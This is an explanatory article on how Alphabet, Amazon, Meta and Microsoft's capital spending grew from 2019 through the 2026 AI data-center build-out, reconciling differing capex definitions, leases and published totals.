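# Growth of Big Tech capital spending from 2019 to the 2026 AI build-out

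## What capital spending is and how the companies report it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last more than a year, such as land, buildings and servers. It excludes wages, electricity and other running costs. Four American technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, together spent about $80 billion on capex in 2019 and roughly $383–410 billion in 2025. By the end of October 2026, their plans for the year totaled $720–740 billion. The companies attribute the rise mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), which needs data centers full of expensive chips. The totals are given as ranges partly because the four companies define capex slightly differently.

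Alphabet owns Google and YouTube and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Amazon runs online shops and the warehouses behind them, and rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office and rents out computing power through Azure. Analysts call a company that runs data centers on a very large scale a hyperscaler. They differ on which companies qualify, and some add the software company Oracle to these four.

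### What a data center contains

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, the computers that store and process data, along with cooling equipment and a heavy supply of electricity. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear. The two main kinds of chips are central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary software, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models.

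An asset's useful life is the time a company expects to use it. Jassy put it at more than 30 years for data centers and five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear. AWS typically spends the money 6 to 24 months before it can start billing customers.

Most of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived equipment. On its earnings call of July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that roughly two thirds of its capex in the quarter to June went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, puts the share for the quarter to September at about three quarters. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, presented this mix to analysts in July as a protection against overbuilding, since a company can slow its chip orders quickly if demand weakens. That protection applies only to future orders. Installed chips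 lose their value within about six years whether or not there is demand for them, and the company must then replace them to maintain its capacity.

### Buying, leasing and promising to buy

A company that buys its servers outright records the payment in its cash flow statement, which tracks money coming in and going out. Its cash capex is the cash it pays for property and equipment in a period.

A company can also lease buildings. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit. The company records the building as an asset and the obligation as a debt, which it pays off over the lease. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in its notes on the companies' cash flow that such a lease commits a company to future payments but involves little cash at signing. An operating lease counts as rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating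 leases, and it changed the dividing line between the two in July 2026 by raising the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years.

Operating leases can be large. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Amazon (2026) reported acquiring $24.9 billion of assets under operating leases over twelve months, compared with $4.0 billion under finance leases. None of the $24.9 billion appears in its capex. The figure does not measure computing capacity, because Amazon leases warehouses and shops as well as data centers.

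Purchase commitments are contracts to buy equipment, energy or capacity later. Equipment bought this way enters capex only when it arrives or the company pays for it. Electricity never does, because it is a running cost. Some commitments are more binding than others. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the three months to March, describes the company's open purchase orders as generally cancellable in full or in part, while some of its energy contracts run for 20 years.

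Figures for future spending usually come from guidance, a company's own public forecast, which may be a range, a single number or a minimum. In July 2026, Meta (2026) expected capex of $130–145 billion for the year, and Microsoft expected more than $50 billion for the quarter ending in September. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft actually spent $45.2 billion in that quarter.

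Microsoft's fiscal year, or accounting year, ends in June, while those of the other three companies end in December. July to September 2026 is therefore the third quarter at Amazon but the first quarter of fiscal 2027 at Microsoft. The companies' quarters start and end on the same dates, so Microsoft's total for a calendar year can be calculated by adding its four quarters from January to December.

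### How the definitions differ

The companies do not share a definition of the capex figure that their executives quote on earnings calls. Epoch AI encountered this problem when it added up the spending of the four companies and Oracle, and its methodology notes describe what Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each include. The entry for Amazon below is based on the company's own filings.

| Company | Cash purchases | Finance leases | Equipment received but not yet paid for |
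|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Full value of new leases | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Repayments of principal only | No |
| Alphabet | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes, less proceeds from sales and incentives | No | No |

Suppose each company leased an identical data center under a ten-year finance lease worth $1 billion and paid off the debt in equal quarterly instalments. Microsoft would add $1 billion to its capex in the quarter the lease began. Meta would add $25 million a quarter for ten years, and Alphabet and Amazon would add nothing.

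To compare the companies consistently, Epoch AI adds each company's cash purchases to its new finance leases instead of using the company's own total. Meta does not report new finance leases in the form Epoch AI needs, so the group infers them from changes in Meta's balance sheet and warns that the result may be too low. Epoch AI leaves out operating leases because analysts include them less often and the data are coarser, and it acknowledges that this understates what the companies invest in capacity.

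Amazon reports its capital spending after subtracting proceeds from property and equipment sales and from incentives, which are payments from equipment vendors. In its March filing, the company gives "cash capital expenditures" of $43.2 billion for the quarter, which equals the $44.2 billion of property and equipment purchases in its cash flow statement less $969 million of these proceeds. Its annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026) likewise gives net purchases of $128.3 billion, compared with about $131.8 billion before proceeds.

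That difference is much smaller than the one between what Amazon pays for and what it receives. In the March quarter, Amazon added $54.8 billion of property and equipment, including leased equipment and equipment it had not yet paid for. This measure is close to Microsoft's definition of capex, and the total is more than 25% above the $43.2 billion that Amazon quotes. Such differences help explain why published totals for 2026 vary.

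### A worked example: Microsoft from April to June 2026

On its July call, Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex for this quarter, $35.8 billion of cash paid for property and equipment, and $5.6 billion of new finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. The last two add up to $41.4 billion, which is $0.4 billion more than capex. The difference reflects timing and rounding. Microsoft counts equipment in capex when it arrives but records the cash when it pays suppliers, and in this quarter it paid for slightly more than it received.

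Operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before any investment, was $55.4 billion. Free cash flow is what remains after cash capex:

$55.4 billion − $35.8 billion = $19.6 billion

Microsoft calculates free cash flow by subtracting the $35.8 billion, not the $41 billion, from operating cash flow. Had it paid cash for the sites it leased, its free cash flow would have been $14.0 billion. Only the interest on the $5.6 billion in leases reduces free cash flow later, because repayments of lease principal count as financing cash flows. Rent on operating leases does reduce operating cash flow, and Hood cited higher payments of this kind as a drag on the quarter. A building therefore lowers Microsoft's free cash flow at once if the company buys it with cash, gradually under an operating lease, and hardly at all under a finance lease. In its annual report, Amazon similarly warns that its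 free cash flow omits repayments of debt principal and that its mix of cash and other financing may change over time.

### A server purchase in cash flow and in profit

When a company buys a server, it deducts the cost from its profit over the server's useful life, rather than all in the year of purchase. The amount deducted each year is called depreciation.

Take an invented company that pays $10 billion for servers on the first day of the year and expects them to last six years, after which they are worth nothing. Depreciation is $10 billion divided by six, or about $1.67 billion a year. Assume also that the servers go to work immediately, that they bring in $3 billion a year after running costs, and that there is no tax. In billions of dollars:

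| Year | Free cash flow | Free cash flow to date | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.0 | −7.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

Over six years both measures come to $8 billion, but the company reports a profit from the first year and doesn't recover its cash until the fourth. Losses from a bad purchase can also be slow to appear in reported profit. If the servers brought in only $1.5 billion a year, the company would lose $1 billion in total, but it would report a loss of less than $0.2 billion a year unless it wrote down their value. Reported profit also depends on how long the company assumes the servers will last. If it assumes five years instead of six, depreciation rises to $2 billion a year and annual profit falls to $1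 billion, though the cash paid stays the same.

When purchases grow every year, depreciation lags far behind them. Amazon's depreciation and amortization of property and equipment was $12.8 billion in the quarter to March 2026, less than a third of its cash capex. For the quarter to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion and its highest operating margin ever, but it had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the preceding twelve months.

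### Capital spending is not the same as AI spending

All the figures so far are company-wide, and none of the four companies publishes the exact share of its capex that goes to AI. The view that AI drives the growth is based on the companies' own descriptions, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Those descriptions are imprecise. For instance, Amazon wrote in October 2026 that the increase in its purchases "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence", but didn't say how much of the increase went to AI.

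*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's filing for the March quarter shows roughly how spending divides by business. AWS accounted for $41.5 billion of the $54.8 billion of additions to property and equipment, about 76 percent, and most of the rest went to the North American business, which includes shops and warehouses. The AWS figure includes more than AI spending, because AWS also rents out storage and ordinary computing.

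Counting GPUs would not show how much of the spending is for AI either, because AI agents also use CPUs, and the same CPU can serve an agent or a payroll system. On the July call, Microsoft attributed its spending on CPUs and GPUs to customers who build products on AI and non-AI infrastructure together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that CPUs matter as much as GPUs for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

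Capex also excludes some of what the companies spend on AI. AI researchers' salaries and rent on data centers under operating leases are running costs. In the March quarter, Amazon bought $15.0 billion of shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and recorded the payment under acquisitions and other investments, not capex.

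## Combined spending from 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2025, the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew about 5.4-fold in cash terms and about 4.7-fold with finance leases included. Spending rose quickly during the pandemic and fell slightly in 2023. It then grew by more than half in both 2024 and 2025, and the companies' forecasts for 2026 imply even faster growth.

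### Annual totals on two measures

Charles Fitzgerald has published a yearly count of capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, including finance leases, on his blog Platformonomics for about ten years. His *Follow the CAPEX* puts the three companies' total for 2019 at almost $73.5 billion. That total excludes Meta, which Fitzgerald first included in the edition for 2024. Meta, then called Facebook, spent close to $16 billion in 2019, which brings the total for all four to about $89 billion.

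The table extends that calculation to 2025. Its cash column shows the companies' total payments for property and equipment, taken from their cash flow statements, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and growth rates are calculated from unrounded totals.

| Year | Cash capex | Growth | Cash plus finance leases | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
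| 2019 | 69 | | 89 | |
| 2020 | 95 | 38% | 113 | 26% |
| 2021 | 128 | 34% | 143 | 27% |
| 2022 | 151 | 19% | 159 | 11% |
| 2023 | 147 | −3% | 155 | −3% |
| 2024 | 228 | 55% | 251 | 62% |
| 2025 | 376 | 65% | 416 | 66% |

Amazon's accounts agree with Fitzgerald's figures. Amazon (2026) reported acquiring $2.9 billion of property under finance leases in 2025. Adding this to its $131.8 billion of purchases gives $134.7 billion, the figure in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

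*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the investment company Vanguard, provides a rough check on the cash column. It does not list the companies it covers. From 2020 to 2024, its totals are $2–13 billion higher than the table's cash totals, which suggests that it includes cash spending by the same four companies and a smaller fifth. Vanguard's 2025 figure of $416 billion matches Fitzgerald's total for that year, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two series differ by $10 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2020.

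The lease column is not perfectly consistent, because it uses Microsoft's and Meta's own definitions of capex, which differ. Until 2023 it also includes Amazon's build-to-suit leases, which cover buildings that a landlord builds to Amazon's specifications. These leases made the largest difference in 2021, when Platformonomics counted $73.7 billion for Amazon with them and $68.1 billion without.

The gap between the two columns was $20 billion in 2019, about $8 billion in 2022 and 2023, and $40 billion in 2025. Amazon accounted for most of it at first. Its annual report, as reproduced by the filings database CapEdge, shows $13.7 billion of property acquired under finance leases in 2019 and $1.4 billion under build-to-suit arrangements. Amazon later stopped leasing most of its servers, and Microsoft began leasing large data center sites. Microsoft's 2025 capex of $118 billion included about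 $83 billion paid in cash and $29 billion in finance leases. The remaining $6 billion or so was mostly equipment it had received but not yet paid for.

Amazon's shift from leases to cash also distorts the cash column. In 2020, according to Platformonomics, cash rose from about half of Amazon's capital outlay to 75%, while the amount it financed with leases fell by 8%. Some of the 38% growth in combined cash capex that year therefore came from Amazon changing how it paid for servers. With leases included, combined growth was 26%.

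### Where $80 billion, $383 billion and $410 billion come from

The commonly quoted total of about $80 billion for 2019 is roughly halfway between the cash figure of $69 billion and the lease-inclusive figure of $89 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from Amazon. Amazon (2020) reported operating cash flow of $38.5 billion and free cash flow of $25.8 billion for 2019, so its purchases after proceeds from sales and incentives were $12.7 billion. Its purchases were about $17 billion before those proceeds, and almost $32 billion when leases are included.

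No single definition of capital spending gives $80 billion for the group. The total is about $79 billion if Amazon's spending is counted as net purchases plus finance leases and the other three companies' as cash purchases alone. The $80 billion figure is adequate as a round number but a poor base for growth rates. It understates the growth in cash spending to 2025 (4.7-fold instead of 5.4-fold) and overstates the growth in spending including leases (5.2-fold instead of 4.7-fold).

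For 2025, the published totals differ because of Amazon and Microsoft. Alphabet's capex was $91.5 billion and Meta's $72.2 billion. The table adds these two amounts to various versions of the other two companies' spending, in billions of dollars:

| Amazon | Microsoft | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 134.7 (purchases plus finance leases) | 118 (calendar 2025) | 416 |
| 128.3 (purchases less proceeds) | 118 (calendar 2025) | 410 |
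| 131.8 (purchases) | 89 (calendar 2025 without finance leases) | 385 |
| 131.8 (purchases) | 88 (fiscal year to June 2025) | 384 |
| 128.3 (purchases less proceeds) | 88 (fiscal year to June 2025) | 380 |

The second row accounts for the higher of the two usual figures, which *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026) puts at about $410 billion. That figure adds up spending as each company prefers to define it, so it includes Microsoft's new leases but not Amazon's.

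The source of the lower figure, $383 billion, is less certain. It may use Microsoft's fiscal 2025, which ended in June, instead of the calendar year. That alone would lower the total by $30 billion, to $380 billion. To reach $383–384 billion, the calculation must also count Amazon's purchases before subtracting proceeds. But keeping the calendar year and leaving out Microsoft's finance leases gives nearly the same result, so either method could have produced the figure. The first method replaces the second half of 2025, when Microsoft was spending fastest, with the second half of 2024. The second covers the right months but omits the leased sites.

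Other totals for 2025 were circulating when the companies announced their plans for 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft projected $495 billion for the year, up 61%. This implies about $307 billion in 2025, or $380 billion with Meta. A Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) described planned spending of about $650 billion as an estimated 60% increase, which implies about $406 billion in 2025. On the same day, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gave the same forecast but cited Bloomberg's calculations for a 2025 total of $359 billion, which would make the increase 81%. A total that low requires Microsoft's share to be about $65 billion, roughly what the company paid in cash in the fiscal year to June 2025.

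### From slow growth to annual rises of more than 60%

Capital spending was growing slowly in 2019. The combined total for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rose by 7%, though Alphabet's own spending fell by 6%. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019* (2020) covers 20 large cloud and internet companies. Their total capital spending rose by only 1%, partly because Apple cut back sharply, but their data center spending rose by 11%.

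The pandemic brought two years of fast growth. The three-company total rose by about $51 billion between 2019 and 2021, and Amazon accounted for about $42 billion of the increase. Much of this money went into warehouses and deliveries. Amazon's finance chief told analysts that just under 40% of its 2021 capex was for computing infrastructure. The growth in these years is therefore weak evidence of a data center boom, and AI had little to do with it.

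Growth in combined spending, including leases, slowed to 11% in 2022. Platformonomics noted that Meta increased its spending by 67% to $32.0 billion. Meta accounted for about $13 billion of the group's $16 billion increase. Amazon cut its spending by 9% after two years of expansion.

The group's total fell by 3% in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), Amazon cut its capex by 20%, while Alphabet raised its capex by 2% and Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT in its data centers, by 45%. Meta's spending fell to $28.1 billion. The gap between Microsoft and Amazon was wider in the third quarter, when Microsoft's spending rose by 70% and Amazon's fell by 19%, according to Platformonomics' *TGIF #28* (2023).

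Fitzgerald estimated that about $9 billion, or 22%, of Microsoft's capex in 2023 was for AI. The company had for years spent a steady 13–14% of revenue on capex, and he attributed the 2023 jump of about four percentage points to AI. The estimate assumes that the rest of the business would have kept to its old ratio, which nobody can check from the accounts. It does suggest that substantial AI spending had begun at Microsoft while the combined total was still falling.

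All four companies set new spending records in 2024. Their combined spending, including leases, rose by $96 billion that year and by $165 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald attributes the delay between ChatGPT's release and the rise in spending to the time that construction and procurement take, even at companies with data centers around the world. Alphabet's infrastructure spending, for instance, took more than a year to pick up noticeably.

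Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 66–78%. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of spending, which assumes a constant growth rate.

Epoch AI's rate, which includes Oracle and starts in the middle of the 2023 pause, is higher than the 62% and 66% growth in the annual totals for 2024 and 2025. The narrow interval means that the eleven quarters lie close to a single curve, but it is little help in predicting how long spending will follow that curve.

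Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends the trend to $770 billion for the five companies in 2026, but notes that company statements and analysts suggested slower growth at the time. Forecasts have since risen, and by October the plans of the four companies other than Oracle were within $30–50 billion of the $770 billion.

### Quarterly spending in 2026

Year-on-year growth increased in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion for July to September and over $515 billion for the first nine months. His growth rates also make it possible to work out the quarters of 2025, which add up to his annual total of $416 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

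| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 77 | 133 | 72% |
| April–June | 97 | 172 | 77% |
| July–September | 114 | 210 | 84% |
| October–December | 128 | 205–225 (needed to meet guidance) | 60–76% |

CFO Dive gives a slightly lower total of $112.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025 because it uses a smaller figure for Amazon. From that base, spending grew 87% by the third quarter of 2026.

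The last row is the companies' combined guidance for the year, $720–740 billion, minus their nine-month total. It implies that they will spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, with a drop at Amazon offsetting increases at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. To meet their guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, Meta $49–59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion, which together is 25–40% more than they spent in the third. Amazon would have only about $41 billion left to spend, after spending $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

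Part of Amazon's apparent drop comes from mismatched definitions. Its $220 billion guidance covers cash purchases after proceeds, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures are before proceeds and include finance leases. A similar mismatch occurred in 2024. Platformonomics pointed out that Amazon forecast $75 billion for the year in October and finished at $83.9 billion. After proceeds and without leases, Amazon spent $77.7 billion, so most of the overshoot came from how the spending was counted.

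The mismatch is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly half, because leases and proceeds together came to $6.4 billion in all of 2025. Unless Amazon signed unusually large leases in the third quarter, it will either cut its spending sharply in the fourth quarter or exceed its forecast. If Amazon repeated its third-quarter spending and the other three companies met their guidance, the group's total by Fitzgerald's count would be $758 billion to $778 billion.

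### How the forecasts for 2026 rose

The companies revised their plans three times after the first announcements in late January and early February. The last column of the table adds back $15 billion of leases that Microsoft's guidance has excluded since its accounting change in July. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Announced by | Combined guidance | With Microsoft's reclassified leases |
|---|---|---|
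| Early February | about 650 | about 650 |
| End of April | 695–725 | 695–725 |
| End of July | 720–745 | 735–760 |
| End of October | 720–740 | 735–755 |

Microsoft had given no forecast for the calendar year, so Fitzgerald assumed at least $140 billion for it in the February total. In April, Microsoft announced $190 billion, according to Platformonomics. The difference accounts for about $50 billion of that month's increase in the combined total, though some of it may reflect a low outside estimate rather than a change in Microsoft's plans. The rest of the increase came from Meta and Alphabet.

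The totals published in July depended on how the writer treated the leases. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) kept Microsoft at $190 billion because the company had moved the $15 billion into another category without reducing its investment. It gave a total of $735–750 billion, although the upper ends of the four forecasts add up to $760 billion. In October Fitzgerald switched to Microsoft's new figure of $175 billion and restated the July total as $720–745 billion. Morales's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) used $745 billion, the top of that range.

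The October revision was the first of the year to lower the combined total, though only slightly. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, but Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity delivered late, which may move the spending into 2027. In early November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put expected spending for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier. That comparison fits the 2024 total including leases. The increase over 2024 cash capex alone would be slightly more than threefold.

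The combined forecast rose from $645 billion in February to $745 billion in October. Both totals use the midpoints of the forecast ranges and count Microsoft's leases in the same way.

### Component prices

Part of this increase reflects higher prices for the same equipment. Amazon warned in February that the supply of memory chips, which hold the data a processor is working on, could affect its results. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that demand for memory had pushed up prices in the first half of the year, and left open whether they would keep rising. Fitzgerald observed that complaints about component costs had replaced complaints about scarce capacity on the companies' April earnings calls, and concluded that a dollar of capex was buying less new capacity than before.

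Microsoft said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending. It expected them to add roughly $5 billion in the quarter to June. If that estimate was right, higher prices accounted for more than half of the rise in its capex from the previous quarter, which was about $9 billion. In July, Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing the cost of memory. It said even the higher amount would not buy enough capacity to meet demand.

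Alphabet, by contrast, attributed its July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity. Neither Alphabet nor Meta disclosed the added cost from higher prices.

The amounts from Microsoft and Amazon total $45 billion, which is up to 45% of the $100 billion rise in the combined forecast during the year, but only 14% of the expected growth over 2025. With Microsoft's reclassified leases added back, the midpoint of the October guidance is $745 billion, about $329 billion more than the companies spent in 2025.

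The true share is probably higher, because Alphabet and Meta buy memory too. A rough range comes from assuming that all four companies face the same price effect as Amazon (9% of its planned spending) or as Microsoft (13%):

| Assumption | Spending due to higher prices | Share of the increase over 2025 | Growth in 2026 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amounts Microsoft and Amazon gave | $45 billion | 14% | 68% |
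| All four affected like Amazon | $68 billion | 21% | 63% |
| All four affected like Microsoft | $98 billion | 30% | 55% |

After removing the effect of higher component prices, spending would grow by between 55% and 68% in 2026, compared with 79% without the adjustment and 66% in 2025. Higher prices could therefore account for all of the apparent acceleration. But even on the highest estimate of the price effect, about 70% of the additional spending in 2026 goes on more or better equipment and buildings. These calculations are approximate because Amazon's $20 billion measures only the change since its February forecast, which may already have included some price increases, and Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it was comparing with.

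## Amazon: warehouses first, then data centers

Amazon spends more on capital projects than any of the other three companies. Its total is the hardest to interpret because it includes warehouses and delivery networks as well as data centers. About four fifths of the growth in its investment from 2019 to 2021 came from outside its cloud business, AWS, but AWS accounted for about three quarters of the growth from 2023 to 2025.

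Amazon doesn't publish cash capex for each business. It does publish each one's additions to property and equipment, which include leased and unpaid equipment. Amazon's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for 2025, covers the last three years in the table below, and the same note in older annual reports covers the first four. Secdiver, a database of company filings, lists the same company-wide totals. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

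| Year | Cash purchases | Purchases plus leases | Additions at AWS | Additions elsewhere | AWS share of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16.9 | 31.9 | 13.1 | 17.0 | 44% |
| 2020 | 40.1 | 54.0 | 16.5 | 41.4 | 29% |
| 2021 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 22.0 | 50.3 | 30% |
| 2022 | 63.6 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 46% |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 51% |
| 2024 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 62% |
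| 2025 | 131.8 | 134.7 | 96.5 | 45.9 | 68% |

The third column follows the Platformonomics method and leaves out small build-to-suit leases after 2023. It does not equal the sum of the two columns to its right, because additions include equipment not yet paid for and are net of vendor incentives.

### 2019: most new AWS equipment was leased

Amazon's cash purchases in 2019 were $16.9 billion, out of a total of almost $32 billion. Finance leases accounted for $13.7 billion of the difference. Most of the leased equipment went to AWS, which acquired $10.6 billion of property under finance leases that year, according to Secdiver's data. That was about four fifths of everything AWS added, so Amazon's cash purchases exclude most of the cloud business's new equipment. Amazon also repaid $9.6 billion of principal on finance leases in 2019, which doesn't count as cash capex.

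AWS then switched from leasing to buying, and its new finance leases fell to $3.5 billion in 2021 and about $0.25 billion in 2022. Amazon's cash purchases almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, while its purchases and leases together only doubled.

In his Platformonomics post on 2019, Fitzgerald called Amazon's total capital spending "pretty useless" as a guide to AWS and guessed that AWS accounted for less than half of it. AWS's share was 44%, according to the segment figures.

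### The pandemic expansion was mostly logistics

Amazon's additions outside AWS almost tripled, from $17.0 billion in 2019 to $50.3 billion in 2021. AWS additions grew by about 70%, but they accounted for only $9 billion of the $42 billion total increase.

Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told analysts in February 2022 that about 30% of the company's capital spending went to warehouses and just under 25% to transport, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Logistics therefore made up more than half of the total.

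The Stack attributed the share for computing infrastructure, just under 40%, to AWS, but AWS received only 30% of the additions in 2021. At least part of the gap exists because Amazon assigns the servers that run its shops to its retail segments. Olsavsky told analysts that Amazon is itself a large customer of the infrastructure. The two percentages may also use slightly different totals.

### The cut in 2023 and the recovery

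Amazon's additions fell by $24 billion between 2021 and 2023. Additions outside AWS dropped by $27 billion as the company slowed the expansion of its logistics network, while AWS's additions rose slightly.

AWS cut its additions by about 10% in 2023, a decline Platformonomics calls unprecedented. But the rest of Amazon cut its additions by 29% and accounted for more than three quarters of the total reduction. Because most of the reduction was in warehouses and deliveries, it is poor evidence of how Amazon viewed AI in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

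The recovery in 2024 started from a low level. AWS's quarterly additions more than doubled during the year, from about $7.9 billion in the first quarter to $18.2 billion in the fourth, according to OpenCapital's *Property, plant, and equipment additions*. The first-quarter figure is the annual total minus the later quarters. Additions outside AWS grew by 38%. Fortune (2024) reported that warehouse automation and robotics contributed to the increase, alongside data centers.

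Amazon underestimated how much it would spend in 2025. In February 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported that the company planned to spend about $100 billion that year. Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* reported a forecast of $125 billion in the autumn. Amazon ultimately spent $128.3 billion, by its own definition of capital spending. AWS's additions rose 81% to $96.5 billion.

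At the end of 2023, Amazon's North American retail business held $93.6 billion of property and equipment, after depreciation, and AWS held $72.7 billion. Two more years of spending raised the AWS figure to $190.1 billion by the end of 2025, more than half of the company's total.

AWS occupies little space for the value of its property. The property list in Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives it about 57 million square feet, less than 8% of the floor area that Amazon assigns to its three segments. Servers cost far more per square foot than shelves do. Leasing exaggerates the contrast, because buildings under operating leases don't count as property. The North American business leases 95% of its space, while AWS owns about half of its space.

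### Why Amazon's total overstates data center spending

Fitzgerald considers attributing all of Amazon's capex to AWS the most common error in reading the company's accounts. By his figures, this error counts almost $40 billion of 2025 retail spending as data center spending. Quartz (2026) went further, reporting that Amazon had spent about $130 billion on AI investments that year, which was roughly the whole company's capex, including warehouses and delivery equipment.

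Fitzgerald puts AWS's share at 72%, which is slightly too high. He divides AWS's additions of $96.5 billion by the company's purchases and leases of $134.7 billion, but only the additions include equipment that Amazon had received and not yet paid for. Amazon's total additions were $142.4 billion, so AWS's share was 68%, and the other businesses added about $46 billion.

Even the corrected share understates data center spending, because Amazon divides its servers and networking equipment among its segments according to use. A server that runs the online shop counts toward a retail segment, even if it stands in the same building as one rented to a bank. Amazon assigns most of its technology infrastructure to AWS, so data center spending in 2025 was only somewhat more than $96.5 billion.

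This division also makes quarterly figures unreliable. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, AWS's additions fell from $20.5 billion to $16.0 billion, while the North American business's rose from $5.1 billion to $11.3 billion. Amazon warns that the use of shared equipment varies with the season and new products, so some of this swing may have come from reassigning servers rather than from a pause in building for the cloud.

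### From $200 billion to $220 billion in 2026

In February 2026, Amazon announced plans to invest about $200 billion during the year, 56% more than in 2025. Analysts had expected $146.6 billion, and the shares fell. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Jassy cited strong demand for existing services and "seminal opportunities like AI, chips, robotics, and low earth orbit satellites", but did not say how much of the $200 billion would go to each.

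Amazon raised its planned capital spending to $220 billion in July and attributed the increase to memory prices. The increase is therefore little evidence of a change in its ambitions, since the company expected to pay more for equipment it already wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy expected the capacity shortage to continue in 2027.

Amazon kept its 2026 spending forecast at $220 billion in October. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, according to D'Innocenzio, who reported that investors were worried about the cash going into AI. But the spending plan had not changed, and *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) noted that revenue, profit and advertising growth had all missed expectations, as had the profit forecast for the holiday quarter.

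Amazon's cash capex rose 43%, from $53.1 billion in the second quarter to $75.9 billion in the third, according to 陆's (2026) report on the earnings call, *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. With the first quarter's $43.2 billion, the nine-month total was $172 billion. The forecast uses the same definition as these amounts, so it leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, 37% less than in the third. The $41 billion calculated earlier from Fitzgerald's figures is lower because his count includes leases, so mismatched definitions explain only about $7 billion of the apparent drop. If Amazon instead repeated its third-quarter spending, it would finish the year at about $248 billion.

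Platformonomics puts third-quarter spending at $78.7 billion including leases, of which $51.1 billion went to AWS. Fitzgerald also writes that AWS accounted for more than 73% of the total and grew by 102% in a year. But $51.1 billion is 65% of $78.7 billion, and only 81% more than the $28.3 billion that OpenCapital lists for AWS in the third quarter of 2025. Both of Fitzgerald's percentages imply about $57 billion for AWS, so the dollar figure may be the mistake. A range of $51–57 billion is safer than either number alone.

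At any value in that range, AWS's property additions for the quarter exceeded its $46.0 billion in sales. AWS added about 27 cents of property for each dollar of sales in 2023 and about 75 cents in 2025.

### What the money buys

Jassy describes capacity as a combination of power, data centers and chips. The chips are mainly Nvidia's and Amazon's own Trainium, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, which covered the October 2025 earnings call. By then, AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in the previous twelve months and planned to double its total by the end of 2027.

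Trainium is an AI processor that Amazon designs as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. One of its largest uses is Project Rainier, a group of data centers that AWS built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* reported that Project Rainier was operating by October 2025 and that customers had reserved all available capacity on second-generation Trainium chips.

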